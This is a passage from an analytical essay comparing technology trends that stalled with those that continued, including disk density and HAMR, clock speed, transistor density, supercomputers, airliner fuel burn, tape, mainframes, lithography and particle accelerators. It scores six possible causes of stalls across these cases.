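Around the same time, mergers reduced the industry to three manufacturers. Toshiba bought Fujitsu's disk business in 2009, Seagate bought Samsung's in 2011 and Western Digital bought Hitachi's in 2012. Fewer companies make fewer independent attempts at a new method and have less reason to fear that a competitor will succeed first. After Western Digital switched to microwaves, Seagate seems to have been the only maker with HAMR as its main plan. A fourth or fifth company might have solved the head problem sooner. But Seagate missed its 2010 date before the floods and the two largest mergers,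 so they can't have caused the original delay.

Flash memory, which stores data as electric charge in chips, probably mattered more. It has no moving parts and reads data much faster than a disk. By Lauhoff and Shahidi's figures, flash cost about $70 per terabyte in 2025 and disk about $15. If both prices fell steadily at the rates they give for 2012 to 2025, flash went from almost nine times the price of disk to less than five times over that period.

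The price per terabyte matters less for small amounts of storage, because even the smallest disk drive needs a motor, heads and a case. Half a terabyte of flash costs about $35 at these prices, which a laptop buyer will pay for the speed. For a data centre that stores a million terabytes, the difference between flash and disk comes to $55 million. Flash therefore took over laptops and most desktop computers, while disks kept bulk storage. Manufacturers sold about 650 million disk drives in 2010 and roughly a fifth as many a year by the mid-2020s.

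The loss of these markets left fewer drive sales to fund research. It also removed the products in which manufacturers could try a new recording method on a small scale. Toshiba's first perpendicular drive was a single-disk, 1.8-inch model for portable devices such as music players. Manufacturers had to prove HAMR in data-centre drives with 20 heads, for customers who test a new model for months before buying it.

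However, flash also gave disk makers a strong reason to raise density. Disks had to stay much cheaper per terabyte than flash to keep their remaining customers, and raising density is the main way to do that. The engineering problems therefore seem to best explain why HAMR was late, though weaker competition and a shrinking market may have added a few years.

### Drives on sale in 2025 and 2026

Seagate was still the only company mass-producing HAMR drives in early 2026. In January 2025 it was sending customers samples of a 36 TB drive. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers* reports that Seagate began shipping a 44 TB model to two large cloud companies in March 2026, and that this model probably doesn't use shingling.

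Western Digital's largest drive in 2025 held 32 TB. 鲍 reports in *西部数据电话会*, a Chinese article on the company's October 2026 earnings call, that Western Digital's 40 TB ePMR drive should make up half of its data-centre shipments by early 2027. The company expects to ship HAMR drives in volume in the first half of 2027. Toshiba began sampling 30–34 TB drives in March 2026 but had not yet released them in October, according to Shilov (2026) in *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom*. Toshiba also has HAMR on its roadmap.

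| Maker | Largest drive in 2026 | Recording method | TB per disk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 44 TB | HAMR | 4.4 | Shipping to cloud companies |
| Western Digital | 40 TB | ePMR with shingling | – | Shipping in volume |
| Toshiba | 34 TB | Microwave assistance with shingling | 3.1 | Samples |

If the 2025 density record belongs to Seagate's 3.6 TB disks, a 4.4 TB disk stores about 2,600 gigabits per square inch. Most customers buy lower-capacity drives than those that use these disks. Blocks and Files' *Seagate beats revenue forecast as datacenter disk demand surges* (2026) reports an average capacity of 23 TB for Seagate's data-centre drives at the end of 2025.

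Storage has become more expensive lately despite higher density. Seagate's price per terabyte rose by 10% in the year to mid-2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *STX Stock Rallies As Much As 9% After-Hours On Q4 Beat*, and Western Digital's rose by 28% in the year to that autumn. AI companies and cloud providers want more storage than the manufacturers can supply, and for now much of the benefit of HAMR goes to Seagate's shareholders. Both companies say they will meet demand with denser disks rather than more drives.

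### Has the trend resumed?

Density is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Seagate's best ordinary drive in 2023 held 2.4 TB on each disk. If its 5 TB disks arrive in 2028, capacity per disk will have grown by about 16% a year since 2023. That is almost twice the rate from 2012 to 2025, but well below the 28% a year from 2005 to 2012.

Even this may be hard to sustain, because part of it is a one-off gain from the change of method. Seagate's laboratory results give a better idea of the long-run rate. They rose from 3 TB per disk in early 2019 to 5 TB in January 2023 and 7 TB by January 2026, or about 13% a year. Product capacity can grow faster than this only while products are catching up with the laboratory. If products remain five years behind, 7 TB disks will go on sale around 2031, and growth in product capacity from 2026 will average only about 10% a year.

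Seagate's management sounds more optimistic. 鲍 (2026), in *希捷电话会*, reports that the company expects the total capacity of its data-centre drives to grow by about 25% a year without a large increase in investment. Capacity could grow at that rate for a few years even if density grew much more slowly. The average drive held 23 TB at the end of 2025 and the largest now holds 44 TB, so customers could increase their average by 25% a year for almost three years by switching to the largest existing model.

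The schedule is also slipping again. In 2020 Seagate promised 50 TB drives for 2026. TechRadar's *Seagate reveals more on its 50TB HDD plans* now puts expected production in 2028 and large volumes around 2029. Seagate has warned that denser disks spend longer in its factory machines, which can slow output. The industry had forecast a density of 10 terabits per square inch for 2025. If density grows by 13–16% a year from its 2025 level, it will reach that figure between 2035 and 2038.

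## Which measures kept improving in the same industries?

Transistor density, supercomputer throughput, airliner fuel efficiency and tape density kept improving after a related measure in the same industry had slowed or stalled. Stalled trends alone can't show what caused the stalls, because the same conditions may also have been present where improvement continued. For example, clock frequency and disk density both ran into physical limits, but so did transistor density, which kept growing.

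The table pairs each slowed or stalled measure with one that continued under similar companies, budgets and physics.

| Slowed or stalled | Growth a year | Kept improving | Change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency, 2004–2026 | 2% | Transistor density, 2004–2022 | +28% |
| Single-thread performance, 2017–2025 | 10.5% | Total throughput of the top 500 supercomputers, 2014–2026 | +43% |
| Airliner cruise speed, since 1958 | none | Fuel burned per tonne-kilometre, 1970–2024 | −1% |
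| Hard-disk density, 2012–2025 | 8.5% | Tape density, about 2013–2019 | +30% |

Some of these measures may have improved faster because others had stalled, so the pairs are not controlled experiments. Chip designers shifted effort from raising clock speeds to adding cores, and Boeing used much of the technology from its cancelled Sonic Cruiser in the fuel-saving 787.

### Transistor density

*The future transistors* (Cao, Bu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large chip held about 100 million transistors in 2003 and more than 100 billion by 2022. The count therefore grew about 44% a year, but some of the increase came from larger chips. Intel's Prescott Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors on 112 square millimetres, or 1.1 million per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor from 2022, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre.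 Between these two chips, density grew about 28% a year. This rate may be slightly too high, because graphics processors usually pack transistors more tightly than chips with a fast clock, such as the Pentium 4.

Shrinking transistors became difficult at about the same time as raising clock frequency, because the transistors' insulating layer couldn't get thinner than about seven atoms without leaking current, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*. In 2007 chipmakers switched to insulating materials such as hafnium oxide, which can be thicker without weakening the controlling electrode's effect.

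Two other changes helped. In 2003 Intel began to strain the silicon, stretching or squeezing the crystal so that charge moves through it faster. In 2011 it introduced fin-shaped transistors, in which the electrode wraps around the silicon to switch it off more completely. The three methods reached products about four years apart, much as the claim of stacked S-curves predicts.

Chipmakers kept paying for smaller transistors because they could still use the extra ones without generating much more heat. A faster clock makes every active transistor use more power, but an extra transistor uses little when idle. Designers could add caches, more cores or circuits for tasks such as video, and leave much of the chip idle at any moment.

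*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) roughly estimates that processor performance nearly doubled with each generation before 2000, and that faster clocks contributed about as much as the better designs that extra transistors allowed. The end of clock growth removed only the gain from faster clocks.

Transistor density is probably growing more slowly now. The Shape of Code dates the slowdown in shrinking to around 2014 and notes that process names such as "5 nanometres" no longer match the size of anything on the chip. Cao and colleagues cite an industry roadmap in which the transistor's controlling electrode stops shrinking when it is 12 nanometres long in fast chips and 14 in low-power ones. Density could still rise after that if engineers narrow the other parts of the transistor or stack transistors.

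### Parallel throughput

Throughput is the total amount of work a computer does per second, however many cores share it. Graphics processors have high throughput because they run thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 could do about 0.35 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, and the H100 can do about 67 trillion, an increase of 39% a year. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, compared with about 155 for the older card, so throughput per watt grew more slowly, at about 26% a year. It still grew more than twice as fast as single-thread performance did over roughly the same years.

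The longest record for supercomputers is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest machines on a standard test, solving a large set of linear equations. eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer* puts their combined speed at 308 petaflop/s (million billion operations a second) in November 2014. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports 18,740 petaflop/s in June 2026, a 61-fold increase, or 43% a year. The fastest machine on that list, LineShine in Shenzhen, has a clock frequency of only 1.55 GHz, less than half that of a 2004 Pentium 4, but makes up for it with 13.8 million cores.

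This growth has slowed. *Green HPC* (2024) finds a clear break in the second half of 2013, but the slowdown began earlier at the bottom of the list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) reports that the speed of the 500th machine grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55% a year after that. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) lists the 500th machine at 2.13 petaflop/s in June 2024 and 2.66 petaflop/s two years later, an increase of only 12% a year.

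Total speed grew by 51% a year over the same two years, largely because of a few huge machines. LineShine accounted for 59% of the increase in the first half of 2026. The next list, in November, had 27 new machines, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026).

It's hard to tell how well this reflects computing in general, because the list includes only machines whose owners submit a score, and the owners of many large AI clusters don't. Slow growth at the bottom of the list may mean that universities and companies are renting computing power instead of buying new supercomputers.

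Some recent gains also depend on less precise arithmetic. The standard test uses 64-bit numbers, while a second test lets a machine do most of the calculation with shorter numbers and then correct the result to the same accuracy. A SoftBank machine with Nvidia's B200 chips ran 24 times faster on the second test than on the standard one. Shortening the numbers can provide large gains only a few times, though, because going from 64 bits to 4 takes four halvings.

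### Fuel burn

Fuel burn per seat-kilometre for new airliners fell by 51% between 1960 and 2008, or 1.5% a year, although the planes got no faster. These figures come from *Efficiency Trends for New Commercial Jet Aircraft, 1960 to 2008* (Rutherford and Zeinali, 2009), which used flight-simulation software to estimate the fuel burn of about 25,000 new jets and weighted each model by its sales and use.

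| Period | Yearly fall in fuel burn per seat-kilometre |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.3% |
| 1970s | 0.6% |
| 1980s | 3.5% |
| 1990s | 0.7% |
| 2000–2008 | 0.0% |

The engine maker Rolls-Royce had estimated a larger fall, 70% by 1997. Rutherford and Zeinali argue that earlier studies relied on a few models, mostly long-haul, and ignored how many of each were sold.

Improvements in aircraft fuel burn nearly stopped between 1990 and 2008. Rutherford and Zeinali link this to cheap fuel from 1987 to 2004 and a shortage of new designs. They also suggest that manufacturers used better technology to make aircraft fly farther and carry more instead of saving fuel. If so, the industry could have kept reducing fuel burn but had too little reason to.

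Progress then resumed. *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (Hameed and Rutherford, 2025) found that fuel burn per tonne-kilometre fell by 3.5% a year from 2015 to 2019, as airlines received the Boeing 787, the Airbus A350 and versions of older models with new engines. The average decline over 1970–2024 was about 1% a year.

From 2020 to 2024, fuel burn rose by 0.4% a year. Hameed and Rutherford attribute this to a lack of new models, since only four entered service in those years and 99% of deliveries were of older types. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their data for the late 1990s, fuel burn per tonne-kilometre fell by only 0.2% a year even though 32 new types entered service, the most of any five-year period. Airlines were also buying more regional jets then, which burn more fuel per tonne-kilometre.

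Another long pause now seems likely. Apart from the 777X, Boeing plans no new type before the mid-2030s, and Airbus plans no successor to the A320neo until after 2035. Hameed and Rutherford, of the International Council on Clean Transportation, cite research suggesting that manufacturers could cut fuel burn by up to 2.2% a year until 2034 with technology that would pay for itself. Manufacturers might dispute that figure, since the council wants stricter fuel standards.

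Even so, small improvements in fuel burn were more useful to airlines than small improvements in speed. A slightly more efficient aircraft saves money on every flight without changes to schedules or fares, whereas saving passengers even an hour means paying for the fuel to overcome much more drag.

### Magnetic tape

Tape stores data in magnetic particles on a long plastic ribbon, and heat can flip those particles just as it can flip the grains on a disk. Yet tape density kept growing while growth in disk density slowed. *Tape and the Cloud* (Decad and Fontana, 2019) reports that tape density grew about 30% a year over the previous six years, and disk density less than 15%. Fujifilm's *Future Tape Technology* gives 34% a year for tape from 1994 to 2018 and 7.6% for disks over roughly the last decade of that period. Fujifilm makes tape, but its figure for disks is close to the 8.5% from IBM's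 researchers.

Tape density could grow faster than disk density because tape's bits were much larger. BackupWorks' *Tape Media* quotes a 2019 industry roadmap in which tape has 50 to 100 times fewer tracks per inch than disk. Tape is flexible and shifts slightly as it moves past the head, so its tracks have to be wide. Engineers could therefore raise density by positioning the head more precisely, long before the particles became too small to hold their magnetisation. For this reason, Fontana and colleagues predicted in 2012 that tape density would probably grow faster.

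The same roadmap projected 40% growth a year until 2029, when tape would store 278 gigabits per square inch, according to the abstract of a 2024 talk at CERN. In the laboratory, researchers have already recorded 317 gigabits per square inch on tape coated with strontium ferrite particles. Even at that density, each bit takes up almost seven times as much area as on the densest disk sold in 2025. Tape is repeating the earlier progress of disks, which had reached 278 gigabits per square inch by about 2008.

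Tape products have fallen behind the roadmap. The capacity of IBM's largest cartridge grew about 20% a year, from 20 TB in 2018 to 50 TB in 2023. The laboratory result suggests that heat wasn't the obstacle. One possible reason for the lag is that very few companies still develop tape drives.

Despite its lower density, a tape cartridge can hold as much as a disk drive because it contains hundreds of metres of tape. But finding a file takes 50 to 60 seconds on average, compared with 5 to 10 milliseconds on a disk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Future of Data Storage is (Still) Magnetic Tape*. Tape therefore suits archives and backups but couldn't replace disks for data people use every day.

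### How CMOS replaced bipolar chips in mainframes

Engineers had overcome a power limit in computing before the clock stall of the 2000s. Around 1990, the fastest mainframes, the large computers that banks use to process transactions, ran on bipolar transistors. The logic circuits in these machines drew current even when they weren't switching. CMOS, the technology in personal computers, pairs two kinds of transistor so that one is off whenever the other is on. As a result, a CMOS circuit draws little power except when it switches.

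The top mainframes that IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi released in 1990 all needed water cooling. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS* reports that each of their bipolar chips had 10,000 to 20,000 gates and used 20 to 30 watts. The processor chip in IBM's G5, a CMOS mainframe from 1998, used about 25 watts but had seven million transistors for logic alone, according to two of its designers (Slegel and Averill, 1999). At about four transistors per gate, that is more than 100 times as many gates for the same power.

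IBM decided in late 1992 to abandon bipolar chips, according to the Dutch magazine Computable. It announced its last bipolar mainframe in 1993 and its first CMOS one in 1994. The CMOS machines were cheaper to buy and run but slower. IBM kept shipping bipolar machines to customers who needed the speed, and it let others link several CMOS machines to share the work.

Hitachi kept improving its bipolar chips and added some CMOS circuits to them. The museum says Hitachi's 1995 design was three to four times as fast as a single-chip CMOS processor. Two years later, IBM's G4 ran at 63 million instructions per second (MIPS) per processor, while Hitachi's Skyline reached 140 to 150, according to Tech Monitor.

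Most mainframe customers accepted slower processors, but the largest often didn't. Prickett Morgan, a journalist who covered the industry, cites Hitachi surveys in which 4% of customers bought 40% of the computing power each year. Hitachi had captured half of those customers' purchases, up from its usual share of 5–10%.

CMOS caught up with bipolar technology within a few years. Nextgov's *IBM rolls out new CMOS products* (1997) reports that IBM announced that year that the G4 matched its last bipolar system, and that the executive in charge called it "much less expensive than bipolar [technology] could ever hope to be." The G5 matched the Skyline the next year, at about 150 MIPS per processor, though the museum dates CMOS's parity with bipolar to 1999. IBM's customers therefore waited four to six years for CMOS to match the fastest bipolar machines, well short of a ten-year stall.

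By then CMOS mainframes were also getting hot. Tech Monitor reported that the G4 could have reached 80 MIPS at full clock speed but would have needed water cooling. The fastest G5 came with a chiller.

Bipolar technology hadn't reached a hard limit when IBM dropped it, since Hitachi was still making it faster. IBM switched mainly because CMOS was cheaper and improving quickly. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a substitute will arrive when a technology reaches its limit, but it shows that customers will accept lower speed for a time if they save enough money.

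### Why superconducting logic couldn't do the same

By the early 1990s, manufacturers were selling millions of CMOS chips in personal computers. Those sales funded each new generation of CMOS, whether or not it was good enough for a mainframe. Superconducting logic had no comparable market in 2005, so its development depended on government money.

Mainframe makers could build CMOS chips on silicon wafers with much the same equipment they used for bipolar chips, and Hitachi combined both types of transistor on one chip. Superconducting circuits use different materials, so a company selling them would have needed a separate factory for a product with few buyers.

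CMOS could make up for its slower transistors by fitting more of them on a chip. According to Computable, IBM said in 1997 that one of its air-cooled chips had as much computing power as 400 chips in a water-cooled bipolar mainframe. Signals that stay on one chip travel much shorter distances, and one chip costs far less to assemble and cool than 400. The G5's processor chip had 25 million transistors, some of which made up 256 kilobytes of fast memory. Superconducting chips were less dense and didn't have enough fast memory.

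*Superconductive Electronics* (Bairamkulov and De Micheli, 2024) describes how IBM worked on superconducting computers from the 1970s and gave up in the mid-1980s. The early circuits were slow to switch from 1 back to 0, which limited them to a few gigahertz, about the same as the fastest semiconductor circuits of the time. Researchers solved that problem in the late 1980s, but by then CMOS was improving rapidly.

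Bairamkulov and De Micheli, who work on superconducting processors, expect them to compete with CMOS within the next decade, but the gap is still large. In 2023 researchers ran a superconducting adder and multiplier at 56 GHz, or 56 billion operations a second. Nvidia's H100 GPU does about 1,200 times as many, even though its clock runs below 2 GHz.

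## What separated the trends that bent from those that continued?

In the trends that slowed or stalled, further gains from the current method had become very expensive, and the substitute was worse in some other way that mattered to buyers. Usually the substitute also needed parts, materials or software that nobody yet made in quantity.

### Six possible causes

The cases so far suggest six factors that might explain why a trend stalls. Each is stated as a claim that can be true or false of a particular case.

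| Factor | Claim |
|---|---|
| Steep cost | Near a physical limit, each further gain from the current method costs much more than the last |
| Worse substitute | The substitute does worse on something else that buyers need |
| Satisfied buyers | Buyers stop paying extra for more of this measure |
| Cheaper route | Buyers can get much the same service for less without raising this measure |
| New suppliers | The substitute needs a new supporting industry while the old method keeps improving |
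| Law | Law or public opposition blocks the substitute |

The next table scores the four measures that slowed or stalled, then five that continued. "Partly" means the claim holds only for some buyers, for part of the period or in a weaker form.

| Case | Steep cost | Worse substitute | Satisfied buyers | Cheaper route | New suppliers | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency (stalled) | Yes: power rises with up to the cube of the clock | Yes: superconducting chips lacked memory | No: buyers still wanted faster programs | Yes: more cores and more work per cycle | Yes: superconducting chips needed their own factories | No: no ban |
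| Single-thread performance (slowed) | Yes: doubling speed takes 6.5 times the transistors | Yes: Itanium was slow on ordinary programs | No: finance and supercomputing wanted faster cores | Partly: more cores, if programmers can split the work | Yes: as for clock frequency, and Itanium needed better compilers | No: no ban |
| Cruise speed (stalled) | Yes: drag climbs near the speed of sound | Yes: Concorde burned over six times the fuel per passenger | Partly: few would pay the extra fare | Partly: a cheaper seat but a slower trip | Partly: special engines but ordinary airports | Partly: banned over land |
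| Disk density (slowed) | Yes: smaller grains lose their data | Yes: HAMR heads wore out too soon | No: data centres wanted larger drives | Yes: more disks in each drive | Yes: heads with lasers, new films on glass disks | No: no ban |
| Transistor density | Yes: an insulating layer was down to seven atoms | No: new insulators and fins also cut leakage | No: designers used the extra transistors | No: no cheaper way to fit in more circuits | Partly: some printing methods needed new materials | No: no ban |
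| Parallel throughput | No: twice the chips cost about twice as much | Partly: programmers had to split the work | No: owners kept buying larger machines | No: the work still needed the calculations | No: existing chip factories made the processors | No: no ban |
| Airliner fuel burn | Partly: bigger savings took ever larger fans | No: new engines were quieter too | Partly: fuel was cheap from 1987 to 2004 | No: airlines still had to buy the fuel | No: same manufacturers and airports | No: noise rules favoured new engines |
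| Tape density | No: bits were far above the size limit | No: more precise heads had no drawback for users | No: archives needed more space | Partly: more tape in each cartridge | No: same tape and drive makers | No: no ban |
| Mainframe speed | Partly: bipolar chips needed water cooling | Yes: CMOS was slower for four to six years | Partly: most customers accepted less speed | Yes: several CMOS machines linked together | No: personal computers had already built the industry | No: no ban |

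All four trends that slowed or stalled faced steep costs, but so did transistor density, which continued, and, to a lesser degree, two other trends that continued. Steep cost may be necessary for this kind of stall, but it isn't enough. Satisfied buyers were about equally common among the trends that slowed or stalled and those that continued. The law played a part only in cruise speed.

The clearest differences between the trends that bent and those that continued are whether the substitute was worse and whether it needed new suppliers. These two problems often occur together, since a product with no established suppliers tends to be expensive and unreliable. The mainframe case helps to separate them, because CMOS was a worse substitute at first, but an industry already produced it and it soon caught up.

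Some substitutes are late because their suppliers aren't ready, but this explains the stall in cruise speed less well. Concorde reached the market and used ordinary airports, so a lack of suppliers can't have been its main problem. Other substitutes work but are still a bad purchase, and Concorde was one of these because it cost too much to run.

### Physical limits that moved

Sahal (1985), in *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues*, attributed limits to a technology's design. He used the term "technological guidepost" for a basic design that sets the direction of later improvements. Engineers usually improve such a design by changing its size or making it more complex, until it eventually collapses "under its own weight".

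In several of the cases, a design reached its limit. The grains on a disk became too small to stay magnetised, and the Pentium 4's pipeline became too long to justify the power it used. But a forecaster can know that a design will reach its limit without knowing when the next one will be ready. It is also hard to know when a design has reached its limit.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied this second problem in optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on chips. She interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and compared its predicted limits with what its machines later achieved. Experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977 because light waves are too long to print very small features. The standard formula is

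smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of the size of the lens. The constant k₁ depends partly on the lens and partly on the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the chip. In the late 1970s, experts took k₁ to be 1, NA to be at most 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength to be about 240 nanometres. These values give a limit of about 1,440 nanometres.

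The limit on NA came from a need for some margin of error in focusing. The depth of focus, the range of distances over which the image stays sharp, is 0.5 × wavelength / NA². Chipmakers wanted it to be three times the smallest feature. With k₁ equal to 1, that requires

0.5 × wavelength / NA² = 3 × wavelength / NA

so NA = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167.

Chipmakers then learned to work with a depth of focus only as large as the smallest feature, which raised the permissible NA to 0.5. Canon and Nikon worked out how to make the larger lenses. Better resists and tighter control of production lowered k₁. The table shows how these changes affect the limit at a constant wavelength of 240 nanometres.

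| Conditions | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| Larger lenses, smaller margin for focusing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 480 |
| The same with better resists, in production | 0.5 | 0.8 | 380 |
| The same in research settings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 240 |

The estimated limit of optical lithography fell sixfold without any change in the light used. When Henderson wrote, experts put the limit at around 200 nanometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. They were wrong again. A later trade-press article by Resor describes a roadmap that called for a new method to print 100-nanometre features, but chipmakers abandoned that plan too and kept improving their optical machines.

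The main rivals to optical lithography were electron beams and X-rays, which have much shorter wavelengths. According to Pease, researchers had drawn lines less than 100 nanometres wide with an electron beam in 1960, so a substitute existed in the laboratory before most of this history began. But the rivals had to beat a method that was also improving. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1,000 to 1,500 nanometres. By 1994 they would have needed to print features of about 100 nanometres to replace optical machines, and IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on them.

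This makes steep cost harder to score in advance than it looks in the table. The apparent physical limit on optical lithography depended on lenses, resists and chipmakers' habits, all of which could change. The formula for the limit on a transistor's voltage, however, contains only the temperature and constants of nature, and cooling a chip enough to matter is very expensive. A forecaster could therefore ask which terms in a limit's formula engineers can change. But the experts of 1977 thought they had good reasons to treat numerical aperture as fixed, and a forecaster today could make the same mistake.

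### Buyers who already have enough

Clayton Christensen studied the disk drive industry, where companies replaced components many times. Henderson reports Christensen's finding that S-curves did little to help companies predict a component's limits, because components often improved dramatically after people expected them to stop. Predictions could also be self-fulfilling, because a company that expected a component to reach its limit moved its engineers to a competing technology, and the old component then stopped improving.

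Overclockers kept trying to raise clock frequency after Intel moved its engineers to dual-core chips in 2004, but even with liquid helium they got only about 50% beyond the fastest chip on sale. It is possible that Intel's move made the stall a self-fulfilling prediction, though in that case overclockers should have found large gains.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that new companies had an advantage over established ones in architecture, the way the parts of a product fit together, but not in components. HAMR is mostly a change of components, and an established company, Seagate, brought it to market. This suggests that mergers among disk makers may have harmed the industry less than one would expect from the number of competitors alone, though a single case can't establish this.

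Christensen's better-known idea, from 1997, is that buyers can have more performance than they need. They may then switch to a product that is worse on the usual measure if it offers something else they value. This describes most mainframe customers, who accepted slower processors to save money.

The idea that buyers already had enough performance fits the stalled cases poorly. A good test is whether they would take more performance at the same price. Air passengers would surely take a faster flight at the same fare, and Boom's plans for Overture depend on that. Data centres still want larger drives. Buyers in these cases wanted more performance but wouldn't pay what it cost, so any explanation has to include why it cost so much.

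### Suppliers who aren't ready

Adner and Kapoor (2016) asked in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* why some new technologies replace old ones quickly and others take decades. They studied all ten new generations of lithography equipment sold between 1972 and 2009. When each generation went on sale, it could print smaller features than the leading one. Customers wanted smaller features and knew about the new equipment. Yet some generations took over within a few years and others never did.

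The proposed explanation has two parts. A new machine is useful only if the products that customers combine with it are ready, which in lithography means the resist and the mask (the template for the circuit pattern). It must also beat the old machine, which may still be improving. The table gives the time from a new generation's first sale until it outsold the old one.

| Masks and resists for the new machine | Old machine | New generations | Time to overtake |
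|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Little room to improve | 4 | 3 years on average |
| Ready | Much room to improve | 1 | 7 years |
| Not ready | Little room to improve | 2 | Never: a third method overtook both |
| Not ready | Much room to improve | 3 | More than 11 years on average |

Lithography machines that used 248-nanometre light were slow to replace the older 365-nanometre machines, taking 11 years to outsell them. They first went on sale in 1988, but the existing resists didn't work well at that wavelength. Conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales rose sharply as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile, better masks reduced the smallest feature the 365-nanometre machines could print from 500 nanometres to 350.

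The evidence for this pattern is not fully independent of the outcomes it is used to explain. Adner and Kapoor judged whether masks and resists were ready by counting trade-journal articles about problems with them, including articles from the first five years after launch. A generation that sold slowly because of some other problem could also have attracted more such articles. They measured the old machine's room to improve by how much it did improve, which nobody could have known beforehand. The experts they interviewed agreed with the classifications, but many knew how each case had turned out.

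However, a trend can continue even when the transition to a substitute is slow. When old lithography machines had much room to improve, chipmakers could wait for the new ones and still print smaller features every few years. Adner and Kapoor note that transistor density stayed on its trend despite many delays to new equipment. An old method that keeps improving delays the substitute but also keeps the trend going, so the claim about new suppliers in the first table combines two conditions with opposite effects.

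A trend is at risk of stalling when the old method has little room left to improve and the substitute isn't ready. Lithography was in this position in the late 1970s. The leading machines used mirrors and were hard to build with a numerical aperture above 0.167, while neither electron beams nor X-rays had suitable resists. A third kind of machine, which used glass lenses instead of mirrors and worked with existing masks and resists, took over within a few years. Clock frequency was in the same position after 2004, but no third method arrived.

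HAMR fits this account only loosely. Adner and Kapoor discuss products that a customer adds to the new machine, whereas most of HAMR's problems were inside the drive. The factor in the table also includes parts and materials that the manufacturer needs. This broader definition applies to more cases, but it also makes it easier to identify a new supplier as a factor in almost any project that ran late.

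### A test on particle accelerators

The six factors were chosen without using particle accelerators, so accelerators offer a separate test. Physicists measure a particle's energy in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses one volt. The highest proton beam energy rose from about 1 million electronvolts in 1932 to about 30 billion in 1960, or roughly 45% a year. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reached 6.8 trillion in 2022, an increase of only about 9% a year since 1960.

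The growth before 1960 came from several kinds of machine. Cyclotrons bend particles into a spiral with a magnet and speed them up with a rapidly alternating voltage. Synchrotrons also use magnets and alternating voltage but keep the particles on a fixed ring, so they don't need a single huge magnet. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) found no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. New types of accelerator mostly continued the trend, as expected from stacked S-curves.

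Conventional accelerators then became too large. *A Brief Review of Plasma Wakefield Acceleration* (Cakir and Guzel, 2019) explains that a straight machine must be longer to reach higher energies. A circular machine needs stronger magnets or a larger ring, and its particles lose energy as radiation. This loss grows with the fourth power of the particles' energy, so doubling the energy in the same ring raises it 16-fold. The loss matters much more for electrons than for protons, whose energy depends mainly on the magnets and the size of the ring.

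*Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* argues that an accelerator's value for discovery depends on the logarithm of its energy, because the masses of known particles are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the energy from 10 to 20 trillion electronvolts would then add about as much value as doubling it from 1 to 2, although it takes ten times as much additional energy.

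Plasma acceleration could make particle accelerators shorter. A laser pulse or a bunch of particles travels through a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their atoms, and pushes the electrons aside. The electrons rush back and overshoot, forming a wave whose electric field gives energy to particles placed just behind the pulse or bunch. In 1985, Chen and Dawson proposed using an electron beam to drive the wave, and the first experiments followed soon after, according to *Plasma Wake Accelerators* (2017). *Particle-In-Cell Modeling of Plasma-Based Accelerators in Two and Three Dimensions* (2015) reports that early experiments accelerated particles over only a few millimetres. Electrons have since gained more than 40 billion electronvolts in a single stage, according to *Plasma wakefield* (2025).

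Plasma's advantage shrinks in a complete machine. *Environmental sustainability in basic research* (2023) puts the energy gain in a plasma at 10 to 100 billion electronvolts per metre. At the lower figure, an electron could reach 1 trillion electronvolts in 100 metres. But the paper estimates that a plasma accelerator for that energy would be 21 kilometres long, compared with 52 kilometres for CLIC, a conventional design. Most of the 21 kilometres must therefore hold something other than plasma, presumably the equipment that drives the wave and the space between stages. With each stage adding 40 billion electronvolts, the machine would need 25 precisely aligned stages in a row.

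A collider also has to produce enough collisions for physicists to see rare events. The blog post *Scaling Laws of Particle Accelerators* describes this as much harder than raising the energy. No plasma machine has yet worked as a collider.

On the six factors, accelerators resemble the slowed cases:

- Steep cost: yes, because conventional machines have to grow with their energy.
- Worse substitute: yes, because plasma machines can't yet provide the beams a collider needs.
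- Satisfied buyers: no, because physicists are designing a larger ring to follow the Large Hadron Collider.
- Cheaper route: partly, because some questions need more collisions rather than more energy.
- New suppliers: yes, because nobody makes a working chain of plasma stages.
- Law: no, because no law stands in the way.

The factors correctly place accelerators among the trends that slowed, but the timing weakens the test. AI Impacts dates the main slowdown to 1960, 25 years before Chen and Dawson's proposal, so the problems of plasma acceleration can explain why growth stayed slow after the 1980s but not why it first slowed. The outcome was also known before the scoring, as in the other cases.

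### Is a stall just a change of measure?

The main objection to this approach is that people can describe any stall as a switch to a better measure, as when chipmakers gave up faster clocks for more cores.

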